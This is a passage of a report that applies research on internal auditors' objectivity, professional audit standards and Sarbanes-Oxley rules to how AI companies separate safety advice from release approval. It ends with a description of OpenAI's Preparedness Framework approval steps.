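A company would need to respond to these cases differently. Telling Tim that he won't be penalised for reporting his own mistakes might be enough to make him speak. It would do little to make the engineer speak, because she doesn't think she has made a mistake.

### Telling loyalty from self-review

De Zwaan and colleagues argue that consulting threatens internal auditors' objectivity through self-review, social pressure and familiarity. They cite the two sale experiments by Lowe and his colleagues, along with Plumlee's *The Standard of Objectivity for Internal Auditors* (1985), an early study of memory and bias. The sale experiments are weak evidence of self-review because the auditors had no earlier work to review. Their results would be the same if auditors were perfectly fair about their own past advice and simply wanted their employer to get a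 good price.

The invented release shows how one could distinguish the effect of company loyalty from that of self-review. Suppose the engineer who suggested the filter, a colleague who had no part in it, and an outside tester with no stake in the launch each rate the severity of the overwriting gap. If both employees call it minor and the tester calls it serious, company loyalty is the more likely cause. If only the engineer calls it minor, self-review is more likely. With one person of each kind, the difference might just be an honest disagreement, so an experiment would need many of each.

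If self-review is the main problem, the company can have one of the engineer's colleagues do the grading. But if the main problem is loyalty, the colleague has the same bias, and the company loses the engineer's knowledge of the model for very little gain. A buyer's auditor who had never met the people selling the phone parts could still have had a reason to think the parts were obsolete.

It is unclear whether loyalty makes internal auditors more or less objective. Barr-Pulliam, whose own experiment concerns separating the two roles, describes earlier research on auditors who identify strongly with their organisation as mixed. An employee who cares about a company may want to protect it from a bad launch as well as from a bad report. In the sale experiments, the employer had an obvious, short-term interest in a higher or lower inventory figure, which would help it in the negotiation. A company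 releasing a model has an interest in launching soon and also in not deleting its customers' files, and a loyal reviewer could reasonably put either first.

### What managers think of auditors who advise

Managers tend to prefer auditors who advise. *The impacts of the use of data analytics* (Betti, DeSimone and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which upper and middle managers read about internal auditors. The experiment varied whether the auditors also did consulting work and whether they used data analytics, which is software that looks for patterns and anomalies in large sets of records. Managers rated the recommendations of auditors who consulted as more relevant. They also expected a better relationship with those auditors, and an even better one if the auditors used data analytics too. Data analytics on its own made auditors seem more competent.

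These are real advantages, because a manager who thinks an auditor's recommendations are relevant is more likely to read them and perhaps to act on them, and a good relationship encourages candour.

But perceived quality differs from objectivity, which managers are poorly placed to judge because the auditor reviews their work. If an auditor decides that a deficiency in a manager's department is not a material weakness, the manager may find the auditor sensible and pleasant to work with, whether or not the decision was right. Managers could therefore rate a lenient auditor as highly as an insightful one.

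Managers may be rating something other than objectivity. Betti and colleagues build on a framework by Trotman and Duncan (2018), who found that people judge internal auditing by what they need from it. Senior managers look mainly at whether it creates value for the organisation. In-house auditors look at whether they have done everything possible to complete the audit properly. External auditors, who must decide how far to rely on the internal auditors' work, look above all at objectivity.

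Consulting improved managers' opinion of internal auditors, but it made external auditors, who have to depend on internal auditors' judgement, think less of them. In an experiment by DeZoort, Houston and Peters (2001), which Yushita summarises, 76 external auditors from the largest accounting firms read about internal auditors who spent their time mainly on auditing or mainly on consulting. They considered the consulting ones less objective, but this made no difference to how much they planned to rely on the internal auditors' work. Consulting led them to budget more hours for their own checks only when the internal auditors could also earn incentive pay.

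In a 2022 draft of their study, Betti, DeSimone and Gray give reasons not to side automatically with the external auditors. They point out that the people Trotman and Duncan interviewed thought of objectivity as a state of mind, which an auditor can keep while advising. They add that when senior managers invite auditors to advise on strategy, this is a sign that the managers think well of them. The first point is fair and agrees with the IIA's own definition. The second is a reason to think the auditors are good advisors, but managers might also invite the auditors who give them the least trouble.

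External auditors' opinions can be biased too. Yushita also describes an experiment by Pike and colleagues (2016) with 107 external auditors, some of whom had helped to plan the internal auditors' work. Those who had helped rated the internal auditors as more objective, and relied on them more, than those who had not. Their help may have improved the plan, which would justify some extra trust. They may also have thought better of the work because they had a hand in it. A board should consider this possible bias when it asks its safety reviewers' closest collaborators whether the reviewers are objective.

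### How solid the evidence is

Few of the studies in Yushita's review observe internal auditors' own judgement. The review covers English-language articles published between 1999 and 2024 and listed in one large citation index. Of its 47 studies of internal auditors' independence or objectivity, 11 are experiments. In most of these, the researchers asked somebody else, usually an external auditor, how objective the internal auditors seemed. Only four used the internal auditors' own judgements, and Yushita regards one of those as an indirect measure. Of the four, only Ahlawat and Lowe's experiment is about taking a client's side. The other three concern auditors' reporting lines or their prospects of promotion into management.

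None of the 11 is the study by Gramling and colleagues, because the review counted only articles with "independence", "objectivity" or "integrity" in the title. The evidence is therefore somewhat better than the review suggests, but not by much, because the missing study is small. Barr-Pulliam cites a 2010 review of research on independence and objectivity by Stewart and Subramaniam, two of the researchers who invented Tim, for the concern that auditors who give both advice and assurance in the same area of a company put their objectivity at risk. Their review came eight years before the experiment by Gramling and colleagues, which is the most direct evidence for that concern.

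Yushita cautions that both ways of measuring objectivity have limits. An outsider's rating measures only how objective someone looks from the outside. An auditor's own judgement in an experiment is a more direct measure, but it may depend on how realistic the story is and who took part. I am not confident about the size of any effect, because there are five experiments on advising or taking sides, most of them small and two of them by Lowe and his colleagues. The direction of the results is more consistent. When internal auditors had a side, or were judging something they had worked on, their answers or their expectations of each other tended to shift the way critics of the dual role would predict.

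Sokupa (2025), in *Ensuring objectives in their dual role of assurance and consulting services*, interviewed internal auditors who both advise and give assurance at South African companies. They recognised the threats to their objectivity, took objectivity seriously and stressed the need to remain professional. This is reassuring about their intentions, but if reviewing their own work makes a fault look smaller to them than it is, they will understate it without realising it.

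The experiments also leave out the adviser's better knowledge of the project, because researchers give everyone the same facts about the company to isolate the effect of the role. They can then measure how much the dual role reduces objectivity, but not whether the extra knowledge makes up for it.

Suppose a model has ten serious faults. The engineer who advised on it knows of nine but dismisses a third of them as minor, so she reports six as serious. An outside reviewer finds only five but grades them all correctly. Despite her bias, the engineer tells the board about more of the serious faults. If she dismissed half of the nine, the board would do slightly better with the outsider. It might do better still if she listed every fault she knew of and the outsider graded them. The board could then learn of all nine, but only if she included the faults she thought were minor.

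## Separating the roles and changing who auditors answer to

If a reviewer's position makes her lenient, a company can change it by assigning advising and judging to different people, offering reviewers a career that does not depend on the managers they review, or having reviewers answer to the board. Researchers have tested versions of all three remedies on internal auditors, and answering to the board sometimes had the opposite effect to the one its supporters expected.

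### Separate teams for advice and assurance

Barr-Pulliam tested role separation with 188 practising internal auditors, who averaged about 12 years' experience. Each played an audit manager at a fictional furniture company. Halfway through the year, one division was on course to miss its profit target, which would cost its vice president an annual bonus. The vice president could reach the target by manipulating the division's earnings, but the auditor's tests would then show an unusual variance. The auditor could choose whether to include it in the final report. Reporting it would reduce the division's profit and probably cost the vice president the bonus.

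Barr-Pulliam randomly varied two facts about the audit department. The department either separated its assurance work from its consulting or combined them. It also either audited the division continuously with automated software or sent auditors once every three years. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely the vice president was to manipulate earnings, and answered yes or no to whether they would report it.

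| Audit department | Expected manipulation (1 to 10) | Would report it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate roles, continuous auditing | 5.32 | 73% |
| Separate roles, audit every three years | 7.17 | 67% |
| Combined roles, continuous auditing | 6.38 | 66% |
| Combined roles, audit every three years | 7.53 | 48% |

Continuous auditing lowered the average expectation of manipulation from 7.35 to 5.85, and separation lowered it from 6.96 to 6.25. Both effects were clearly statistically significant. (The article's text gives F = 25.90 for separation, but its table shows that 25.90 is the sum of squares and F is 11.77.) Separation made more difference when software audited the division continuously, although the evidence for this interaction was borderline (p = 0.054). No managers took part, so the ratings show only what auditors think would deter a manager.

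The reporting answers are more informative about the auditors themselves. About 70 per cent of auditors in separated departments would report the manipulation, against 57 per cent in combined ones. This difference was also of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the figures are compatible with anything from no effect to a gain of about 27 percentage points. Continuous auditing had no statistically significant effect on reporting, and there was no sign that it interacted with separation.

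The effect of separation may also depend on what there is to report. In half of the cases, the vice president could reach the target by cutting advertising. In the other half, the vice president could do so by lowering the estimated share of the division's long-overdue bills that would go unpaid from half to a quarter, although past collections did not clearly support the change. With separate roles, 91 per cent of auditors would report the advertising cut, compared with 75 per cent with combined roles. Most of this gap came from auditors in combined departments that audited every three years, where only 59 per cent would report it. Between 86 and 96 per cent would in the other three groups, so either remedy seemed to be nearly enough on its own.

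For the unpaid bills, the figures were 51 per cent with separate roles and 42 per cent with combined roles, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Many disputes about a release resemble the unpaid bills more than the advertising cut, because reasonable people can disagree about whether anything is wrong. Separation might help less in such disputes, but this half of the experiment had only 98 auditors, so Barr-Pulliam could easily have missed a real effect of nine points.

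The experiment is also a weak test of whether separation prevents self-review. The case described the arrangement in one sentence, which gave developing new software as an example of consulting. None of the participants had advised the vice president. They may have read "separate" as a sign of a well-run department and answered accordingly.

Plumlee's 1985 experiment came closer to testing self-review. As Barr-Pulliam describes it, auditors designed a system of controls and later reviewed either their own system or somebody else's. Those who reviewed their own thought it was stronger, and its malfunctions less severe, than did auditors who had not helped design it. That suggests a colleague from the same department can be a fairer judge. But Church and Schneider found in 1992 that helping to design a system had no significant effect on later audit work, so the bias may be smaller than Plumlee's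 result implies.

A department also needs enough staff to separate the roles. Barr-Pulliam gave the invented company 40 auditors partly so that it could plausibly split them between the two roles, but the average department in a survey of real companies had 13. If a department of 13 assigns four people to advice, the other nine have to cover every subject that needs assurance, including those that only the four advisors know well.

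Barr-Pulliam's results also suggest that auditors' own characteristics affect whether they report manipulation. After allowing for the other factors, auditors with a professional certification had nearly three times the odds of reporting it. Those who said they would take criticism of the company personally were somewhat less likely to report it. Barr-Pulliam could not randomly assign certification or loyalty, so these links are weaker evidence of causation than the result for separating the roles.

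### Auditors who expect a job in management

Many companies use internal audit as a training ground, where future managers spend a few years before moving to another part of the business. Eller (2014), in *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management*, quotes Richard Chambers, then president of the IIA, on the example of an auditor on such a rotation who has just found serious problems in the business unit where he or she most wants to work. Separating advice from assurance would not remove this auditor's conflict of interest, because the auditor may never have advised the unit.

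Rose, Rose and Norman (*Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, 2013) gave 74 internal auditors a case in which managers wanted to record revenue aggressively. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with the managers than auditors in a department that was not a training ground for senior management.

*An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result for 79 experienced auditors from the gaming industry. The auditors worked through a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment, assessed its risks and made a recommendation. Auditors in a management training ground recommended the investment more favourably, as management wanted.

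Eller asked auditors about fraud, which leaves less room for honest disagreement. The fraud was worth either 1 or 30 per cent of the company's net income. Auditors were less likely to report it to their superior when the company was grooming them for management. They were about as willing to report the small fraud as the large one. Grooming also made them see reporting the large fraud as less urgent, about as urgent as reporting the small one.

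The auditors the company was grooming felt just as responsible for reporting fraud as the others did. Eller concludes that they knew their duty but had an incentive not to carry it out. If so, they are more like Tim, the chief auditor in the risk management experiment by de Zwaan and colleagues, than like the engineer who sincerely believes her filter works. But Eller had also expected them to see more personal harm in reporting a large fraud than the others did. They didn't, which leaves the explanation in some doubt.

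Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, found no such problem. In an experiment with auditors in the United States and India, career auditors and those in the role temporarily on their way to management assessed fraud risk and control risk similarly. Reporting to the chief financial officer rather than the chair of the audit committee did not significantly change this comparison.

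Chacko asked for risk assessments, Eller asked whether auditors would report a fraud, and Rose and colleagues asked whether they would resist managers. Career prospects may affect auditors' willingness to act on a problem more than their judgment of how big it is. This would reconcile most of the results, but not those of Hoos and colleagues, who found that a training ground could also shift risk assessments, depending on who received them.

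Some evidence also comes from real companies. *From Compliance to Strategic Partnerships* (Nkansa, Barr-Pulliam and Walker, 2025) reviews a study by Christ and colleagues, which found lower-quality financial reporting at companies that used internal audit as a training ground for future managers. Steady leadership of the audit department and oversight by the audit committee seemed to reduce the damage. The review also describes a survey of 37 chief auditors that linked training grounds to larger reductions in risk and better operating performance. A company that abolishes its training ground may therefore lose something, perhaps because future managers learn about controls there or because current managers listen to them.

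An AI company creates a similar incentive if its safety reviewers usually hope to join the teams that build models. It could bar reviewers from joining a team whose model they recently judged, or require a waiting period before the move. Nkansa and colleagues mention both precautions for auditors, but none of these experiments tested either.

### Reporting to the audit committee

Having auditors answer to the audit committee should protect them from managers who dislike their findings. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after several large corporate collapses, gave audit committees considerable authority over internal auditors. Outsiders seem to find this arrangement reassuring. James surveyed lending officers for *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention* and found that they trusted in-house audit departments more to protect against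 fraudulent reporting when the departments answered only to the audit committee than when they answered to senior management.

Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested whether auditors behave as the lenders assume. In an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, they varied the level of fraud risk and who would receive the assessment. Auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to the audit committee than to management. They also assessed the risk of fraud as lower when reporting to the committee, which Norman and colleagues attribute to the threat the auditors felt.

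The other experiments by Rose and by Hoos found related problems. When Rose and colleagues gave the audit committee more power, auditors became more likely to side with management. Hoos and colleagues were surprised to find that auditors recommended the investment more favourably to the audit committee than to management. The committee and management had conflicting preferences, and the favourable recommendations to the committee matched management's, so the auditors can't simply have been telling each reader what that reader wanted to hear.

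But in the same experiment, auditors' risk assessments in training grounds were closer to management's view when they reported to management than when they reported to the committee. In other departments, the reporting line made no significant difference. Reporting to the committee therefore seems to have protected the auditors' risk assessments but not their advice. With 79 people in four groups, either result could be due to chance, particularly the one that nobody predicted.

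Other experiments are more favorable to audit committees. Gramling and Schneider (2018), in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, asked internal auditors to grade faults in a company's controls. The auditors were somewhat less likely to call a fault in a particular process a material weakness when management had the main influence over their department than when the audit committee did. Nkansa and colleagues describe an experiment by Boyle and colleagues in which 108 auditors assessed control risk as higher when they reported to the audit committee and had to issue an assurance report rather than one that only described their work.

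However, Gramling and Schneider found that auditors overseen by the audit committee might under-report a problem when the committee itself was the weakness. People may find it hardest to criticise whoever oversees them, whether that is a manager or a board. A safety team that answers to the board would find it easier to report that a product manager ignored a failed test than to report that the board keeps approving releases without reading the results.

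De Zwaan and colleagues had expected a close relationship with the audit committee to make Tim more willing to report. They reasoned that auditors fear retaliation less when the committee controls the chief auditor's hiring, pay and dismissal, and that a chief auditor who had built trust with the committee would expect fair treatment after admitting a mistake. The participants apparently did not think such a relationship would be enough to change Tim's mind.

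Changing who the head of a department reports to may also leave the pressure inside the department unchanged. *'Serving Two Masters' and the Chief Audit Executive's Communication* (Hoos, Kochetova-Kozloski and D'Arcy, 2013) found that what a chief auditor emphasised in a message could bias the staff's judgements. The bias was stronger when the auditors had more opportunity to justify their choices, and it led them to remove more controls. If the head of a safety team tells the reviewers that the launch date matters most, having the head answer to the board may not help much.

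### Why a board can make a reviewer more cautious

A manager can often deal with a half-formed suspicion informally. If the safety engineer in the invented release tells the head of engineering that the filter may have a gap, he can ask someone to look at it that afternoon. If she tells the board, its members may order an investigation and ask the head of engineering why he had not told them. She would still have to work with him afterwards. If the gap proved harmless, she would also lose some credibility with board members, who see her only a few times a year.

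A rough calculation shows how this could change what she reports. Suppose that she would lose one unit of reputation by raising a false alarm with the head of engineering, and nine by staying silent about a fault that turns out to be serious. If *p* is the chance that the fault is serious, she does better to speak when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 10 per cent. If she would lose three units by raising a false alarm with the board, she does better to speak only when 9*p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 25 per cent. So if she thought there was a 15 per cent chance that the fault was serious, she would tell the head of engineering but not the board.

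The engineer is not necessarily biased if she waits for better evidence before going to the board. But the auditors in Norman and colleagues' study did more than wait. They gave the board a lower assessment of the risk than they would have given management, and a board has no way of knowing this from the assessment it receives.

The IIA's *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk*, a summary of the same research, suggests that giving boards' audit committees more power may have created new threats to auditors' independence and objectivity. An auditor whom managers can no longer dismiss may instead worry that the committee will dismiss them. Maas and Matějka's survey of controllers raised a similar concern, since controllers with a stronger duty to headquarters also had more role conflict.

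If fear of a false alarm is the problem, a board could make false alarms less damaging to the people who raise them. It could routinely ask for early suspicions, so that raising one does not look like an accusation, and protect people whose suspicions prove wrong. It could also increase the penalty for silence. In the calculation, if the engineer's penalty for staying silent about a serious fault were 27 units instead of nine, she would again speak up when she thought the chance of one was 10 per cent. But she might then report so many faint suspicions that the board stopped reading them. A reviewer who fears punishment for a fault she missed also has a reason to hide it once she finds it.

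### How far the experiments support each remedy

The remedy with the strongest evidence is keeping reviewers' careers independent of the managers they judge. Three of the four experiments on using internal audit as a training ground for managers found that auditors headed for management were more accommodating, and the study of real companies also suggests this. The fourth experiment found no difference, so even this remedy is not certain to help.

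Barr-Pulliam's borderline result and Plumlee's experiment provide some support for separating advice from assurance, but Church and Schneider's result is evidence against it. Separation probably helps most when the reviewer would otherwise be judging her own work.

Reporting to the audit committee has a mixed record. It sometimes led auditors to judge controls more strictly, but it also led them to play down the risk of fraud and to recommend management's preferred investment more favorably. Giving the committee more power backfired in the only experiment here that tested this. The same three researchers ran that experiment and the one on fraud risk, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat both. These results don't show that auditors should answer to managers, who can still rewrite or bury a report, but they do suggest that a board should not assume all is well because a reviewer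 raises few concerns.

All of these experiments used short written cases, and Gramling and Schneider point out that their participants' decisions had no effect on their future pay or jobs. People can easily say they would report an invented vice president, so the 70 per cent in Barr-Pulliam's separated departments may well be too high for real life. The difference between two arrangements is more trustworthy than either percentage, but it could also be wrong, because the fear of losing a real job might widen it or stop nearly everyone from reporting under both.

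People responding to a written case also have no time to learn from each other. An auditor who takes a weak suspicion to the board may bring the next one sooner if the board listens fairly, or may never bring another if the board humiliates them. Barr-Pulliam notes that the experiment covered a single period and could not show how behaviour changes over time.

The auditors in these experiments had no power to stop a project. They assessed risks, graded faults, made recommendations or decided whether to report. A reviewer who can hold a release may be even more cautious about raising concerns, because a false alarm would delay the launch as well as embarrass her. Or she may speak more freely because people have to listen. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

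## The audit profession's rules for auditors who also advise

Internal auditors already have professional rules for the situation these experiments study. They may audit a part of the company they have advised, but only on certain conditions. The current rules, the IIA's *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), took effect on 9 January 2025. The IIA uses "must" for requirements and "should" or "may" for recommended practice. An audit department that can't meet a requirement can try to achieve the same purpose another way, but its chief auditor has to record why.

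### Protecting the audit department's position

The chief auditor answers directly to the board, which authorises his or her appointment and removal. Under the Standards, the board is expected only to give senior managers its views on the chief auditor's pay. *Internal Audit Charter*, the IIA's template for an audit department's founding document, has the board approve that pay.

At least once a year, the chief auditor must confirm to the board that the department is still independent and report any incident that may have impaired its independence. The IIA recommends that the chief auditor and the board meet without management present at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. Regular private meetings might also reduce the fear of raising a false alarm.

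For everyday matters such as expenses, the chief auditor usually reports to a senior manager, preferably the chief executive. If the chief auditor reports to the chief financial officer instead, the IIA sees a possible impairment when the auditors review a function that the officer runs, such as the treasury.

The rules protect chief auditors least when the board doesn't want to hear bad news, because the IIA can't force a board to do its part. If the board refuses, the chief auditor must explain the likely effects and may have to record that the department can't conform with the Standards. Salah asks how to protect chief auditors from losing their jobs for maintaining the integrity of their audits, and suggests that those who have tried every other channel may have to consider whether they can still do the job.

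### When an auditor may review earlier work

The Standards treat advising on an activity differently from being responsible for it. An auditor who suggests how a purchasing department could check its payments is giving advice, but becomes responsible for the checks by running them.

| Situation | What the Standards require |
|---|---|
| An auditor used to be responsible for the activity | The auditor must not assess it. The IIA presumes impaired objectivity if the responsibility fell "within the previous 12 months". |
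| The audit department advised on the activity | The chief auditor must confirm that the advice does not impair objectivity, and choose staff accordingly. There is no fixed waiting period. |
| A manager wants advice from an auditor who used to be responsible for the activity | The auditor must disclose the possible impairment before accepting. |
| The chief auditor temporarily takes on work outside auditing | An independent third party must provide assurance on that work during the assignment and "for the subsequent 12 months". |
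| The chief auditor permanently takes on such work | The company must find another source of assurance on it, such as an outside firm that reports independently to the board. |

The 12 months start when the auditor's responsibility ends. An auditor who set up the payment checks in January and ran them until June would still be within the period the following May.

The 12-month period is best understood as a convention that is easy to check, since an auditor does not automatically become objective after a year. The instruction not to assess one's own former activities has no time limit, and the IIA warns that a chief auditor's temporary job may make people doubt his or her objectivity for longer than 12 months. The experiments tested whether earlier work affects an auditor's judgement, but not how long the effect lasts.

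The rule on advice leaves much more to the chief auditor's discretion. The usual solution would be to give the audit to someone who had no part in the advice. That would help with the self-review that Gramling and colleagues found, but would help less with the loyalty auditors showed in the sale experiments. The chief auditor may also have agreed to the advisory work, and may have nobody else who understands the subject.

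### Disclosing an impairment

An auditor who notices something that may affect his or her objectivity must tell the chief auditor or a supervisor. If the chief auditor concludes that it affects the work, he or she must discuss it with the managers under review, the board or senior management, and decide what to do. The chief auditor could replace the auditor, postpone the audit, narrow its scope or pay an outside firm to do it. If the chief auditor's own objectivity is impaired, he or she must tell the board.

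If the problem comes to light after the audit and affects the actual or apparent reliability of the findings, the chief auditor must still disclose it to the managers and others who may have relied on them.

The IIA is less strict about a problem of appearance alone that arises while auditors are planning their work. The chief auditor may explain to the managers under review why the risk is small, and record the conversation. The board might then never hear about the problem, even though it has to decide how far to trust the audit.

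Disclosure also depends on someone noticing the problem, and an engineer who sincerely believes in her filter may not think she has anything to disclose. A fixed period is cruder but more useful here, because a supervisor can look up who was responsible for the filter in the past year without judging anyone's state of mind.

### Where a safety team fits

The Three Lines Model is the IIA's standard description of who does what about risk. It began as the "Three Lines of Defense", and the IIA (2020) revised it to give more weight to the opportunities that come with risk.

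The first line is the managers and staff who make and deliver the company's products and are responsible for the risks of doing so. The second line is specialists, in fields such as compliance or information security, who support those managers, monitor the risks and challenge decisions. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance about how well everyone else manages risk. The IIA stresses that the lines are roles and need not match departments, so one person can both deliver a product and act as a risk specialist.

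In the hypothetical release, the head of engineering and the builders are responsible for the risk that the model will delete customers' files. The safety engineer acts as a risk specialist when she tests the model and suggests a filter. If she also writes the filter's code and keeps it running, she is helping deliver the product. The reviewer who checks the results for the board counts as an internal auditor only if her department has no part in managing the release.

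A safety team that both advises builders and approves releases is a group of risk specialists with a manager's power. The company can still have the team report to the board, as banks often do with their chief risk officers. The IIA considers this fully consistent with its model, and some financial regulators require it. Reporting to the board would make it harder for a product manager to punish the team for holding a release.

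Changing whom the safety team reports to would not turn its members into internal auditors. According to the IIA, risk specialists are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to, because their support and challenge are part of how managers reach decisions. The board can still learn a great deal from them, and the IIA counts their reports as a form of assurance, but it gives more weight to assurance from people who had no part in the decision.

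### Auditors give opinions and managers approve

Under the IIA's template charter, internal auditors have no operational authority over the activities they review. They don't install systems, put controls in place or approve transactions outside their own department. They can tell managers that a plan is dangerous. If the managers go ahead anyway, the chief auditor reports to the board that management may have accepted too much risk, and the board can then intervene.

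Deciding whether to release a model is part of running the company, so a team that approves releases is not an internal audit function. Even if the team answered only to the board and owned no shares, it would share responsibility for any release it approved. If the model later deleted a customer's files and the board asked the team whether the release had been a mistake, the team would be judging its own work.

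Giving the team only a veto wouldn't avoid this, because the power to stop a release is still authority over it. A harder case is a company whose policy is never to release a model without a favourable opinion from its auditors. That policy would make the auditors gatekeepers in the sense used in this report, and in practice a bad opinion might stop a release as surely as a veto.

Giving an opinion would still differ from making the decision, because managers would have made the policy and could override the opinion. If they did, the board would have the auditors' opinion and a record that managers had gone against it. A team that does both may settle the disagreement in private. For example, a team that wanted 3,000 clean tasks might approve the release after 1,500 because the launch was urgent, and the board might see only the approval.

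The company also needs someone other than the safety team to audit the approvals. If the safety team approved 12 releases last year, an auditor could check how many met the written standard, how many went ahead as exceptions, and whether the team lifted each hold because of new evidence or because a deadline was near. A company that thinks of its approving team as its internal auditors may not realise that nobody is auditing the approvals. This also matters for proposals to bring internal audit to AI companies.

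None of this counts against giving safety staff a veto. Project controllers at the German postal systems company had one, and most people who worked under the arrangement supported it. But the controllers were helping to run the projects, so the board would have needed a report from someone with no part in running them on whether the controllers used the veto well.

### Why external auditors face stricter rules

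US law is stricter with the outside firms that audit companies' accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *Public Law 107–204* (2002), bars a firm from providing eight kinds of service to a company while auditing it. These include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets, taking on management functions and running the company's internal audit. A regulator can add to the list. The firm can still sell the company other services, such as tax advice, but normally only if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.

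The Act restricts the whole firm, so assigning a different partner to the audit doesn't solve the problem. An internal audit department, by contrast, can usually let one auditor advise on a system and another review it.

To limit familiarity between auditors and the company, the Act also requires the lead partner and the reviewing partner to hand over the audit after five years in a row. To address auditors' hopes of a job at the company, it bars a firm from carrying out an audit if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked on the company's audit for that firm in the year before the new audit begins.

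The Act also keeps approval separate from the audit. The company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its financial reports and accept responsibility for its internal controls, and the auditor's opinion does not replace their certification.

Two years before the Act, the SEC, which regulates US financial markets, proposed that an auditor is not independent of a client if it has a mutual or conflicting interest with the client, audits its own work, acts as the client's management or acts as the client's advocate. A safety team that designed a filter and then approved the release would fail at least two of these four tests, because it would be checking its own work and making a management decision.

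The rule is stricter for external auditors mainly because outsiders rely on their work. Investors use audited accounts to decide what a company is worth, but they can't question the auditor about a doubtful figure. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* quotes John Whitehead, a retired chairman of Goldman Sachs, who testified that investors had every right to "depend absolutely" on the integrity of financial statements. Appearances matter more when readers can't check the work, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021) requires external auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". Internal auditors also have to consider appearances, but they can often deal with a problem by disclosing it and reassigning the work.

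Internal auditors mostly report to managers and a board who can question them and find out what advice they gave. Advising is also part of an internal auditor's job, so a ban like the one in the Act would stop them from doing part of their job. An external audit firm can do its main job without selling advice to the companies it audits, and those companies can buy advice elsewhere. A firm that hopes to win a large consulting contract from a company it audits also has a financial reason to keep the managers happy during the audit.

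Internal auditors have the looser rule even though they depend more, financially, on the organization they audit. An internal auditor's salary comes from a single employer, while a large accounting firm has hundreds of clients and can afford to lose one.

Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, describes plans by the SEC to ease US audit rules that followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. The SEC could not repeal the list of banned services without Congress, because the list is in the Act itself.

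If only the vice president and the board use an AI company's safety review, they can ask the engineer directly who designed the filter, and the looser rule may be enough. If the company publishes the review to reassure customers, those customers are more like investors, and the case for keeping advisers out of the review is stronger.

### A safeguard reviewed after four months

Suppose the vice president in the invented example put the release on hold until the company had run a larger test. The safety engineer designed the delete filter in March. In July, the company has results from 3,000 new tasks and wants someone to review how well the filter works. If the engineer were an internal auditor, could she do that review?

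It would depend on what she did in March. If she only proposed a design, and the builders decided whether to use it and then built it, she gave advice and the 12-month rule would not apply. The chief auditor would still have to confirm that her advice did not impair her objectivity. That would be hard to do when the review is about the design she proposed, so a colleague would be the safer choice.

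If she also built the filter and put it into use, she was responsible for it. The IIA would presume that her objectivity was impaired until at least the following March, eight months after the review. She would also have gone beyond an auditor's job, because the template charter does not let auditors install systems. If she kept adjusting the filter until June, the presumption would last until the following June. For an engineer who updated the same filter for a new model every four months, it would never end.

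The restriction would cover the filter but not the parts of the model she had never worked on. However, she should not write the overall conclusion that the model was safe to release, because that conclusion would depend partly on the filter.

Postponing the review, one of the remedies for an impairment, would make little sense because it would delay the launch by at least eight months just so that one particular person could do the review. The company would do better to replace her as reviewer and keep her as a source of information. This is compatible with the IIA's model, in which auditors are expected to work closely with the people they audit.

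If she reviewed the filter anyway and the chief auditor found out in August, he would have to raise it with the head of engineering and others who might have relied on her review, and decide whether somebody should repeat the work.

In fact she is a safety engineer, so the Standards don't bind her. She may test her own filter in July and report what she finds, as risk specialists often do, but the board should not treat her report as independent assurance. Waiting until the following March would not make her an independent judge of the release if she could also approve it. She might be a good person to decide on the release, but someone else would have to tell the board whether she had decided well.

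## How OpenAI approves a release, and the model it shelved in 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, leaves the release decision to its managers. Safety staff test a model and propose safeguards, and a panel called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and a committee of the board can delay the release. This separates advice from approval, as the IIA would want, but the people who approve releases also choose the panel's members.

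Most of the procedure comes from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025). The framework concerns severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each ability has two thresholds. A model that reaches the "High" threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

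### From test results to a decision

Before a release, staff run automated tests of these abilities and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for more, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

If a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which explains how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguard addresses each possibility, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The evidence might include how often hired testers got past a filter, or how long staff took to fix a weakness after learning of it.

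The group can then recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards are good enough, ask for more tests of them, or find them insufficient and suggest something better. OpenAI wants these suggestions to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

| Step | Who advises | Who decides | Who can change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing how a model could cause severe harm | Safety staff and outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership |
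| Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold | Safety staff, through the Capabilities Report | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership |
| Judging the safeguards | Safety staff, through the Safeguards Report | Safety Advisory Group, which then makes a recommendation | Leadership |
| Releasing the model | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a chosen deputy | The board, which can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release |
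| Changing the framework | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a chosen deputy | The board |

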